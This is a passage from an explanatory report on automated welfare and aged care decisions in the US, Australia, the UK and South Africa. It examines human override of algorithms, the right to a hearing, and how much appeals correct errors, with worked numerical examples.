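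|---|---|---|
| Cash aid for poor families with children | −24% | None |
| Food aid | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid, health cover for people on low incomes | −4% | −2% |

The three programmes differed mainly in how often people had to prove that they still qualified. Families on cash aid had to do so every six months and report every change in income in between, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. Even among people who were receiving all three benefits when the system arrived, cash aid fell by 11.5% and food aid by 4.2% over the following three years, while Medicaid barely changed. These were the same people using the same website and call centres, so differences between recipients cannot explain the gap, which was probably caused by more frequent paperwork.

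Among new applicants, the system mostly deterred those who were better off, perhaps because they had less to gain from struggling with it, but it pushed out existing recipients who were in greater need. People who left food aid in the counties that switched had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than those who left it in other counties, and 5.1% higher rates of disability.

Officials could easily have missed this harm, which they would have seen only by looking separately at who was leaving food aid. The people who remained were slightly poorer on average than before, so an official who looked only at that average would have concluded that the new system was directing help to those who needed it most.

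Nobody re-examined these cases one by one, so the declines in the table are not error rates. Some of the people who disappeared from the rolls were probably ineligible, since overpayments of food aid in Indiana dropped sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. But ineligibility alone is unlikely to explain why the losses fell so heavily on the neediest existing recipients.

Cash aid probably recovered because strict time limits meant that most recipients from 2007 would have left within a few years anyway. The lasting fall in Medicaid is more worrying because it continued after the state had gone back to local offices and face-to-face help. The evidence for it is less certain, though, because even the short-term Medicaid result loses statistical significance under a stricter test that allows for neighbouring counties being affected together.

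Indiana's results show the value of help before a decision, when a caseworker can spot a missing document or explain a confusing question. They provide little evidence about whether an official would overturn a bad decision, because Indiana did not remove a fairness check. An agency could have an official review every refusal and still exclude thousands of eligible people by making the forms too hard to complete alone.

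### Why scandals are a poor sample

These programmes are well known because they failed. Michigan's led to lawsuits and Australia's to a Royal Commission, and a programme that pays people correctly seldom leads to either. Suppose 100 agencies automate their decisions and ten fail badly. If researchers and journalists write about eight of the failures and two of the successes, 80% of the published accounts will describe failures, although the failure rate is 10%.

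Some failures are missing from the record too. An agency that wrongly refuses people who never complain will look successful. The published cases therefore cannot show how often automation goes wrong, and including the missing ones could raise or lower the estimate.

There is some evidence that automation has helped. Wu and Meyer contrast their results with earlier studies of the benefits of automatic enrolment and new enrolment technology. Automatic enrolment gives people a benefit without making them fill in a form, so it resembles Scotland's child payment much more than Robodebt. That fits the view that favourable decisions are the safest to automate. But it is not evidence that software can refuse claims or raise debts safely, and evaluations of programmes that have done either successfully are hard to find.

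Remote systems are also far more common than scandals about them. By 2016 every American state let people apply for food aid online, use a call centre or have their interview by phone, up from ten in 2002. Wu and Meyer mention serious trouble in a few places besides Indiana. In Texas, a contractor's system for children's health insurance wrongly ended thousands of cases in its first two counties, and the state cancelled the contract. Starting small limited the damage there, as it did to a lesser extent in Indiana. Australia also piloted Robodebt, but launched it nationally without properly evaluating the pilots.

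The other difficulty is that these governments changed their goals as well as their staffing. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties. Consultants then advised the agency to average earnings when it lacked better information, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. They also suggested removing some of the questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund that received the penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

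An agency with those aims could have made thousands of false findings even with a full staff. The same consultants recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but any examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. Because averaging was the policy and managers wanted more fraud findings, many examiners would probably have agreed with the software.

Ministers set a savings target for Robodebt before the system worked. The package that included it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments. Earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money people owed, because officers had started with the largest discrepancies. The department was therefore seeking large sums from weaker cases while requiring less proof. If it had hired thousands of officers to apply the same rule with the same target, they might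 have caught many of the false debts by talking to people, but the cost of employing them would have kept the scheme from saving what ministers had promised.

To isolate the effect of staff, an agency would have to keep the rule and the number of cases the same, and randomly assign each case either to software alone or to software and an official with time to contact the claimant. An independent team could then re-examine a sample from both groups. The agency could run the trial without anyone losing money by mistake if it held back every refusal and debt until the team had finished.

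## The Australian aged care algorithm that assessors cannot override

All three programmes removed people who used to ask questions before a decision. Australia's newer home care scheme still sends a trained assessor to interview each applicant, but the assessor cannot change the software's result. The dispute over this scheme therefore bears more directly than Robodebt did on whether an override matters.

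Australia's Support at Home scheme pays for help that lets older people stay out of residential care. Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much help each new applicant gets. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based. Most of it is fixed rules in code, but its last layer uses a statistical formula.

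### From an interview to a funding level

Suppose Vera Holt is 82, lives alone and has a disease that is weakening her muscles. Her application goes through five steps:

1. An assessor visits or phones her and enters answers about her health, mobility and circumstances. If the answers call for it, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 standard clinical tests.
2. An algorithm works out whether Vera qualifies for continuing help and, if so, at which of eight levels. It considers what she can do, how well her needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than others like it.
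3. A second algorithm gives her a priority category, which determines how long she waits.
4. An official called an assessment delegate approves the level. The law attaches fixed criteria to each level, so the delegate has no other one to choose.
5. The assessor and Vera agree a support plan within those limits.

The funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a one-level mistake costs between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* in Hindustan Times. At the top of the scale, such a mistake amounts to about four hours of care a week, the health policy researcher Hal Swerissen told SBS.

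A mistake about priority can delay a person's funding by months. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026, urgent applicants got their funding within a month, while standard ones waited seven to eight months. Some people receive 60% of their approved amount while they wait for the rest.

### Why the department removed the override

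Under early guidance, assessors would have been able to override the tool, but the health department withdrew that power before the launch, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The override button still exists, but October 2025 talking points in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) limit its use to short-term care and residential care. Assessors must not use it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, for example, and the department planned to monitor them.

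The department said the law left it no choice, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level. Scarr (2026) objected in *Senate Speech* that the section does not mention overrides, but an explicit ban is unnecessary if the rule already fixes the level for every set of facts. The official who later investigated the scheme also concluded that assessors had no authority to replace a result.

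The algorithm was designed this way because the department wanted people with similar needs to get the same funding wherever they lived and whoever interviewed them. That is a serious reason, given how far American disability examiners differ from one another over similar claims, as do Swedish caseworkers.

However, the algorithm guarantees the same level only for the same answers. Suppose Vera can dress herself on a good morning but not on a bad one. One assessor might record that she manages alone and another that she needs help, and the software would turn that difference into different funding. Banning overrides stops assessors from changing the algorithm's result, but the answers they enter can still vary.

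The ban on overrides also gives an assessor who thinks Vera's level is too low a reason to go back and record more bad mornings. The American doctors who put outpatients on a pre-admission list did much the same. It is unclear how often assessors do this. But a changed answer is harder to spot than an override with a written reason, so a department that wants consistency might do better to allow overrides.

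In its questions and answers, the department responds to a question about whether the calculation allows for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. It describes function, met needs and compounding factors, and concludes that similar people will receive similar funding. It doesn't name any way to account for a circumstance outside those layers.

### What the algorithm learned from

The department built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Experts used the answers in each assessment to estimate how much support the person would need. According to an article in Hindustan Times, the better method is to record what care people receive and then check whether those at each level of need did well on it. The article reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this. It adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate,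 and that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests.

This weakens the claim that the algorithm should prevail over the assessor, because the algorithm's correctness was also judged by human opinion, and the assessor has met Vera. The algorithm may still apply that opinion more evenly than hundreds of assessors would, but the trial does not show whether its levels keep people safer.

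Consultants from Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department. They said their scope did not include testing whether the system performed well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and they treated the department's option to keep one as an important limit on their opinion. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. They also found that fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, had completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not need them, so the trial provided little evidence about people who did.

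Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, has publicly objected to what the department turned it into. She called the scoring algorithm "ridiculously simplistic" in remarks that Scarr read to the Senate, and said, "The worst thing the government did was to disallow assessors to override it." Her complaint is mainly about the scoring, so better interview questions would not resolve it.

### What the requests for review can show

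In roughly the first six months, the department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the entire previous financial year. It had finished 606 of these reviews by early June 2026, and Liao reports their results.

| Result | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
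| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or altered. These people had chosen to complain, so the figure can't be taken as the error rate for all assessments. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that pace only about one person in a hundred has asked for a review. Publicity and the change to a new programme may also explain some of the increase.

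The figures could equally understate the number of mistakes. The department's own staff did the reviews, and the law sets the criteria for each level. If reviewers have to apply the same criteria, they can correct a wrong answer about whether Vera can dress herself, but they would have to uphold a level that follows from correct answers, even if it leaves her without enough care.

### People who are getting worse

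The most common complaints concern people in rapid decline. SocialMag (2026) describes a mother with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, whose family faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a partner of someone with a brain tumour writes that a reassessment moved them from level 3 of the old scheme's four levels to level 3 of the new scheme's eight. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the partner says the new level pays for a fraction of the earlier support.

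A likely cause is that the tool mostly records a person's condition on the day of the interview. If Vera can still walk to her kitchen in March, her answers may put her in a queue until October, when she may no longer be able to stand. An assessor who knows the disease could predict that decline.

In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal disease that causes rapid loss of muscle control, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. The pathway does not cover people with other diseases that progress as quickly.

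Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Providers are paid from these budgets, so they have a financial interest in higher funding levels. The examples show that people who work with the tool can readily find results they consider wrong, but they don't show how common those results are.

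### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. His findings concern the law and the checks around the algorithm. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's levels are clinically right or establish how often people get a wrong one, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

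The main problem Anderson found is that assessors cannot replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. He also found that the public could not learn how the tool turned answers into levels, and he called it a "technological black box". The department had not carried out two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, one on published rules and one on audits. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that the department might still not understand parts of the legal framework it had created.

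The department pointed to its 22,000 trial assessments and to the 200,000 from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. There was no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

He also criticised the department for not checking that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, and for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. The lack of checks complicates the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, because that case depends on their clinical judgement. If some assessors lack the training, the department would need to fix that before giving them the power.

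Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one would change the law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a full review of the assessment laws and the algorithm's rules, clearer explanations of how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the override proposal without committing to act on it.

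### Who should be able to change a result

By the time of the report, politicians had been arguing over an override for months. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to restore it, which the Senate passed on 2 July 2026. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. In August, Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, shut down debate on the bill in that chamber.

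The government proposed a narrower option on the day of the Senate vote. Delegates would refer unusual cases to the head of the department, who could depart from the algorithm's result. The table compares the ways of changing a result as of early December 2026.

| Route | Who can change the result | In which cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Assessor, by changing the answers | Errors in the answers | In use |
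| Review on request | The department | If the person asks in writing within 28 days | In use |
| Referral | Head of the department | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |
| Ombudsman's proposal | Assessment delegate | Clinically inappropriate, or against the person's interests | "Noted" |
| Senate bill | Qualified assessor | Need or priority judged too low | Stalled in the House |

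The referral route suits a tool that rarely fails. If it fails often, cases will queue for one office whose staff have never met the applicants. Either way, someone who has met the applicant must first recognise the failure and think it worth referring.

Ministers argue that a wide override would undermine fairness and slow everyone's access to care. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, put the cost of the bill at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and said it would add around five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls both figures unsubstantiated.

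The gap between neighbouring levels averages about A$9,600 a year, and about 390,000 people had continuing packages in June 2026, so moving all of them up one level would cost about A$3.75 billion a year. If Rae's lower figure of A$6 billion was for one year, assessors would have to raise everybody by more than a level and a half to reach it. If it was for four years, they would have to raise about 40% of people by one level. This rough calculation leaves out people who are still waiting, who would add to the cost. The estimate therefore seems to depend on assessors disagreeing with the algorithm very often. If they did, the government would need to know whether the assessors were too generous or the algorithm set levels too low.

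The argument about waiting times is better. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June, so if an assessor gives one person a higher level than he needs, somebody else may wait longer. But a lack of money may not be the reason for the wait. One member of parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

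On 6 October the government published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. On 16 October the government announced the review route for exceptional circumstances, and it has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of 2027. In late November a Senate committee called in its interim report for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. The committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

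### Data that would settle it

The department could measure what both sides are arguing about by having each assessor record the level and priority she would choose before the software shows its result. The tool already asks for a reason when someone uses the override button, so adding this should be a small change. A second assessor could independently interview some of the same people to show how much assessors disagree with one another.

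Suppose the department does this for 10,000 applicants, and assessors agree with the algorithm on 8,000, go higher on 1,500 and go lower on 500. Those figures alone would give a far better estimate of what an override would cost.

They would not show who was right. An independent team would have to follow people for a year to find out, counting falls, hospital admissions, moves into residential care and unspent budgets. But funding affects all of these, so someone who does well on level 5 may have needed that level of funding or could have managed with less.

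The department could separate the two by lottery. Of the 1,500 people whom assessors would place higher, it could fund a random 750 at one level above the algorithm's result and leave the rest where the algorithm put them. It could give the same increase to a random 750 of the people whom assessors would leave at the algorithm's level. Nobody would get less than under the present rules. If the extra level prevented many more falls and admissions in the first group than in the second, the assessors would have seen a need that the algorithm missed. If it helped both groups equally, the assessors' disagreement would have done little to identify who benefits more from extra funding, and the case for letting them override the algorithm would be much weaker. Funding the 1,500 increases for a year would cost about A$14 million, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the minister's lower estimate for the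 bill.

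## The right to a human hearing, and whether an appeal provides it

Suppose Australia ran that trial and found that the algorithm assessed Vera Holt's needs more accurately than anyone who had met her, including the assessors. Many people would still object if the government set her care without letting her make her case to someone who could change the decision. On this view, the state owes people a human hearing no matter how rarely its software is wrong.

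### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose software wrongly stops 2 benefit payments in every 100 and officials wrongly stop 6. If an argument for a human hearing still works at those rates, it can't depend on catching mistakes.

Someone who is about to lose her income may have something to say about it, and a decision that takes no account of her treats her as an item to sort. Criminal trials suggest wide support for the idea that people should be heard before such decisions are made. If a machine identified burglars correctly 99 times in 100, few people would want courts to jail suspects based on its results without letting them speak, even if juries were less accurate.

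A person affected by a decision needs reasons so that she can accept it or fight it. Software can print reasons, but an official who gives one in a hearing commits to it. Joan Pell, for example, lost her rent supplement because she had two paydays in May. If she shows that this reason doesn't fit her case, the official has to find a better one or change the result.

Finally, somebody should have to answer for the decision. If an official refused Joan, she can ask him why, complain about him and take him before a tribunal. If software refused her, the programmer has never heard of her, the clerk on the phone can't explain the result, and the minister cites average results. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian, says that the state owes people "a human being obligated to listen" before it takes their liberty or property.

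Solove and Matsumi question whether the machine in this comparison is more accurate. They argue that relying only on what can be counted changes the decision itself. If an agency asks which of eight levels Vera's answers match, instead of whether she can cope at home, it may identify the level very accurately and still not have determined whether she can cope.

The case for a hearing is weakest on its price. At the rates above, handing 100,000 decisions back to officials would wrongly stop another 4,000 people's payments, and it would be hard to tell them that they lost their rent money for the sake of their dignity. The argument does better if the hearing comes on top of the software's decision and can only improve the person's position. Such a hearing cannot create a wrongful refusal, so the worst it can do is pay somebody who doesn't qualify. (This would not work for bail or child protection,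 where a lenient mistake can hurt someone else.)

### A hearing before the money stops

The US Supreme Court considered what kind of hearing a government owes in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments without a hearing.

The city's procedure used no computer and involved several officials. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor. The supervisor sent a letter with reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file and to send in a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once. The recipient could then have a full hearing before an independent officer, and received all the withheld payments if he won.

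Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that this was not enough. Before the payments stopped, recipients had to be able to speak to the official who would decide, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. The official had to be impartial, and should state the reasons and the evidence behind the decision.

Brennan thought written statements were unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively. They also could not adapt a written argument to what the decision-maker seemed to think important. Colin Marsh, who missed his appointment because of a burst appendix, could explain this to an official in one sentence, but in a letter he would have to guess which facts mattered.

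The hearing had to come before benefits stopped because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while he waits. Brennan added that looking for food and shelter makes it harder to fight the bureaucracy. He accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid before the hearing to people who turned out not to qualify.

The ruling shows that human review is not the same as a hearing. Nadia Brook, who approves 200 refusals a day, could read every file carefully without hearing from any of the people refused.

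Goldberg v. Kelly gives less support to a hearing "whatever the error rate" than people often assume. Brennan wrote that the hearing before termination had only one function, to protect recipients from losing benefits by mistake. If software made such mistakes less often than hearings did, much of his reasoning would lose its force. The case also concerned people already on welfare, so it would help Colin more than Joan, who was applying for the first time. And because the official must decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence, Colin could have a faultless hearing and still lose his money if the rule had no exception for people in hospital.

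The Court soon narrowed the right. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing and told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, and the value and cost of any further safeguard.

### Hearings that defer to the computer

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argues that automation has made such hearings less useful. People can't prepare if the notice doesn't tell them why the software reached its decision, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. The experiments on officials described earlier found deference in some settings and the opposite in others, so her claim about hearing officers needs testing in actual hearings.

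Citron also argues that *Mathews* works badly for software, because finding out how a system reached its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge £50,000 to find out why the software misreads four-weekly wages, and each wrong refusal costs a tenant £600. Nobody would pay the expert to settle Joan's case alone. But if the software has refused 2,000 people for the same reason, the £50,000 would save them £1.2 million. A judge who weighs one claim at a time would miss this.

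Her deeper complaint is that software makes rules and applies them at the same time. Agencies normally make rules in public, where anyone can comment, and then apply them in individual cases, where the person affected can reply. A programmer who codes a regulation's "monthly income" as income in a calendar month has made a new rule that nobody could comment on, and a hearing about Joan's wages is a poor place to challenge it.

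Citron wants more than additional hearings. She says last century's procedures cannot repair the damage, and would partly replace them with an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which officials look for faults themselves instead of waiting for two sides to argue. That could help people who never complain, but it does less for someone who wants to be heard, which is the weak point of her proposal as an answer to the argument from dignity.

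### A right to a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a justification for such a right and finds none that holds generally. He considers overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. Instead, he proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. This right would cover due process, privacy and equality as well as calibration in the statistical sense.

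Huq doubts that people always find more dignity in a human decision. An official who ranks a claimant in a few minutes may discuss her failings openly or come to dislike her, whereas a machine has no opinion of her. He also thinks that the hope of mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

His most practical objection is that a human check can add more errors than it removes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. This is a reason for caution about giving judges discretion, but sentencing has no agreed right answer, so a wider spread does not prove that the sentences got worse.

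The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Huq would not let machines make decisions that involve moral judgement or where there is nothing measurable to predict. People would therefore still decide whether Colin had a "good reason" for oversleeping after a night at his neighbour's bedside. Huq also accepts that the case of Catherine Taylor is troubling. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, when she applied for housing help, and one conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. But Huq thinks a right to a better tool would protect more people than a right to human review.

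Huq's proposal is weakest when a good tool gets someone's case wrong, because calibration is measured across thousands of decisions. If 2% of an excellent tool's refusals are wrong, each person wrongly refused has received the quality of decision that the right he proposes guarantees, and still can't pay the rent. A person would also need the agency's statistics to know whether it had violated the right. Huq admits in a footnote that he has no complete reply to the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on people taking part in decisions about them.

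A government could give everyone a right to a good system, and a right to a hearing afterwards if they think the system got their case wrong. European and British laws on automated decisions already include a right to contest the result. How much this right helps depends on how many of the system's mistakes appeals reach.

### How many errors an appeal corrects

Let *N* be the number of decisions and *e* the error rate that an independent team would find. Let *a* be the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and *r* the share of those appellants who get the right result.

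The agency makes *eN* wrong decisions. Of the people affected, *aeN* appeal and *raeN* get the right result, which leaves *eN* − *raeN* errors. Dividing by *N* gives the share of decisions still wrong:

*e*(1 − *a* · *r*)

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. If 10% of the 5,000 people affected appeal, and 60% of those appeals succeed, the appeals correct 300 errors and leave 4,700. The error rate falls from 5% to 4.7%.

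| Change | Errors fixed on appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 4,700 |
| Every wrongly treated person who appeals wins (*r* = 100%) | 500 | 4,500 |
| Half of wrongly treated people appeal (*a* = 50%) | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| The software makes half as many errors (*e* = 2.5%) | 150 | 2,350 |

A perfect tribunal would barely improve the result, because so few people reach it. Halving the software's mistakes leaves fewer people worse off than increasing appeals fivefold, which is good evidence for Huq's priorities. Even so, the 300 people had no recourse except the appeal.

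An appeal rate of 10% may be too high an estimate. Only about one in a hundred people assessed by Australia's aged care tool asked for a review, although the people assessed include those whose results were right.

The formula also assumes that appeals never turn a right decision into a wrong one. Huq warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that appeals could increase errors if school grades are contested mostly by wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. In the example, if 2% of the 95,000 correctly treated people appeal and a fifth of them win, that creates 380 new errors. Appeals fix only 300 old ones, so the total rises to 5,080.

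But people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour. In a benefits system, nearly all of the 380 would be people who got money they weren't owed, while the 300 would be people who had gone without money they needed. The total would rise slightly, but hardship would fall.

### Equal errors, unequal corrections

Suppose the same software makes 50,000 decisions about people who live near a free advice centre and 50,000 about people who don't. It gets 5% wrong in each group, and appeals correct 60% of the wrong decisions that people challenge.

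| | Near an advice centre | Far from one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| **If few people appeal** | | |
| Wrongly treated people who appeal | 18% | 2% |
| Errors fixed | 270 | 30 |
| Errors left | 2,230 | 2,470 |
| **If the first group appeals much more** | | |
| Wrongly treated people who appeal | 80% | 10% |
| Errors fixed | 1,200 | 150 |
| Errors left | 1,300 | 2,350 |

When few people appeal, nine in ten corrections go to people with help, but the final error rates stay close, at 4.5% for those with help and 4.9% for those without, because appeals correct so few errors in either group. When appeals become common among those with help, the rates fall to 2.6% and 4.7%, so more people get the right result but the gap between the groups grows.

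An audit of the software would find equal errors and miss the difference, because it arises after the decision. An agency could detect it by comparing the people who appeal, and those who win, with everyone who was refused.

The people with the most to lose are often the least likely to appeal, for the reasons Brennan gave. Someone who has just lost his income has more urgent problems to deal with than writing to a tribunal.

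### What success rates on appeal can show

Some of the best figures on appeals come from British benefits such as Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. Officials make these decisions, so the figures show how appeals work but not how often software is wrong.

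The table draws on DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* and two Benefits and Work summaries of official figures, *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* and *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*.

| Outcome | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| DWP changed the award on reconsideration | 26% | PIP reconsiderations, quarter to April 2026 |
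| The claimant went on to appeal | 34% | Completed reconsiderations of initial PIP decisions |
| DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | Appeals against initial PIP decisions |
| The claimant won at the hearing | 60% | Social security appeals decided at a hearing, January to March 2026 |
| A tribunal hearing overturned the decision | 3% | All initial PIP decisions |

Claimants win 60% of hearings, and tribunals overturn only 3% of decisions. A critic could cite the first figure and a minister the second, but neither is the error rate.

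The 60% applies to people who asked for a reconsideration, still disagreed, lodged an appeal and waited for a hearing. They probably had stronger cases than the people who gave up, and some won with evidence that the department had never seen. The 3% is calculated as if the department had been right about everyone who didn't reach a hearing.

The success rate of appeals reveals little about how often an agency is wrong. Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 decisions, and the first gets 5,000 wrong while the second gets 20,000 wrong. In both, 10% of the wrongly treated people appeal, and 60% of those win. For every five wrongly treated people who appeal, one person whose decision was right also appeals, and loses. The first agency's tribunal hears 600 appeals and allows 300, while the second's hears 2,400 and allows 1,200. Both have a success rate of 50%, although the second agency is wrong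 four times as often.

Of every 100 people who ask DWP to reconsider a decision, 26 get a changed award and 34 go on to appeal, so at least 40 get no change and do not appeal. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and types of decision. Some of the 40 were surely not entitled to more, but nobody knows how many, because no independent person has examined their cases.

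DWP's concessions before appeal hearings also suggest that reconsideration misses a lot. It conceded 45% of the appeals that followed its reviews of existing awards between January 2021 and December 2025, even though it had already reconsidered those decisions. New evidence may explain some of these concessions, and officials may also check a file more carefully when they know a tribunal will see it.

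A reconsideration took 43 days on average in early 2026, and an appeal took about eight months, which is long enough for someone without savings to lose their home. The queue for appeals is also getting longer. According to *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026), social security tribunals received 10% more appeals in 2025/26 than in the year before and dealt with 14% fewer. *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* shows that they received 55% more appeals than in the same quarter of 2025 and dealt with 9% more.

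### An appeal closed to new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about eight million adults with little or no income. Its appeals show that a very low success rate can be as misleading as a high one.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who qualifies by checking applicants against government databases and comparing the money entering their bank accounts with a limit of R624 a month. *SRD court case synopsis* (2023), from the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), which challenged the rules in court with a campaign group, says SASSA counted any deposit as income, including child maintenance, money held for friends, and gifts from relatives to keep applicants from going hungry. The databases were also out of date, and IEJ cites research suggesting that they could exclude up to a third of eligible applicants.

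Suppose a mother with no earnings receives R700 in maintenance for her child. The bank check puts her over the limit, and SASSA rejects her. She can appeal, but she can't submit anything she left out of her application, including the court order that explains the deposit. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the appeal also relied on the same kinds of checks that had caused the rejection. Repeating them on the same faulty records will usually give the same result.

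According to IEJ, between 0.5% and 0.83% of the appeals lodged from July to October 2022 succeeded. In each of those months, between 1.2 and 1.5 million people appealed against a finding that they had too much money, and none succeeded.

Those figures are poor evidence that SASSA was almost always right, though a government could present them as proof. British claimants win about 60% of their hearings, and SASSA was surely not dozens of times more accurate than DWP. If at least half of the people who appealed were entitled to the grant, a success rate of 0.83% would mean that appeals corrected at most 1.7% of the errors that reached them. With *r* that low, more than 98% of the errors would remain even if every wrongly rejected person appealed.

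In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down much of the scheme. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that the rule on appeals was unconstitutional because it kept people from relying on new information. The state had conceded during the case that the appeal process was too narrow and would need to become a complete rehearing with further evidence. To remedy this, the judge deleted the word "not" from a regulation that said what applicants "may not" rely on.

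He also declared the database checks, the bank checks and the online-only application invalid, and ruled that "income" means money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, the mother's maintenance payment would not count as income, so she would not need the appeal.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury said expanding the grant would cost up to R139 billion a year and called further spending unaffordable (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). It also argues that the judge wrongly treated the grant as general poverty relief for about 18 million people, when the state had planned for eight to ten million (allAfrica, *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*). The court reserved judgment. The social development department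 says it can't finalise its plan for a permanent benefit until the court rules (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

The Treasury's argument is about how many people the state can afford to pay. That is a fair concern, but it doesn't justify stopping a rejected applicant from proving that she meets the existing rules. When a budget covers fewer people than the law entitles, the state also has an uncomfortable incentive to keep appeals ineffective, because correcting wrongful rejections increases its spending.

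The judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that appeals were online-only too. The same question therefore applies to *a* in the formula, because only people who could get online were able to appeal.

### What makes an appeal work

An appeal helps the wrongly treated people who use it if it meets four conditions:

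- **The letter gives reasons that the person can contest.** "Income over the limit" gives Joan nothing to check. "£700 on 2 May and £700 on 30 May, counted as one month's pay" shows her what to dispute. Clearer reasons raise both *a* and *r*, and they may also save some people from appealing when the decision was right.
- **Payment continues until the decision.** This protects people like Colin, who already had a benefit. It costs more as the queue grows. If 100 people who don't qualify appeal and keep £400 a month, the agency loses £320,000 over eight months but only £80,000 over two. Continued payment therefore puts some of the cost of delay on the government, which can shorten the queue, instead of on the claimant, who can't. New applicants like Joan have no payment to continue, so they need a fast decision or a provisional award.
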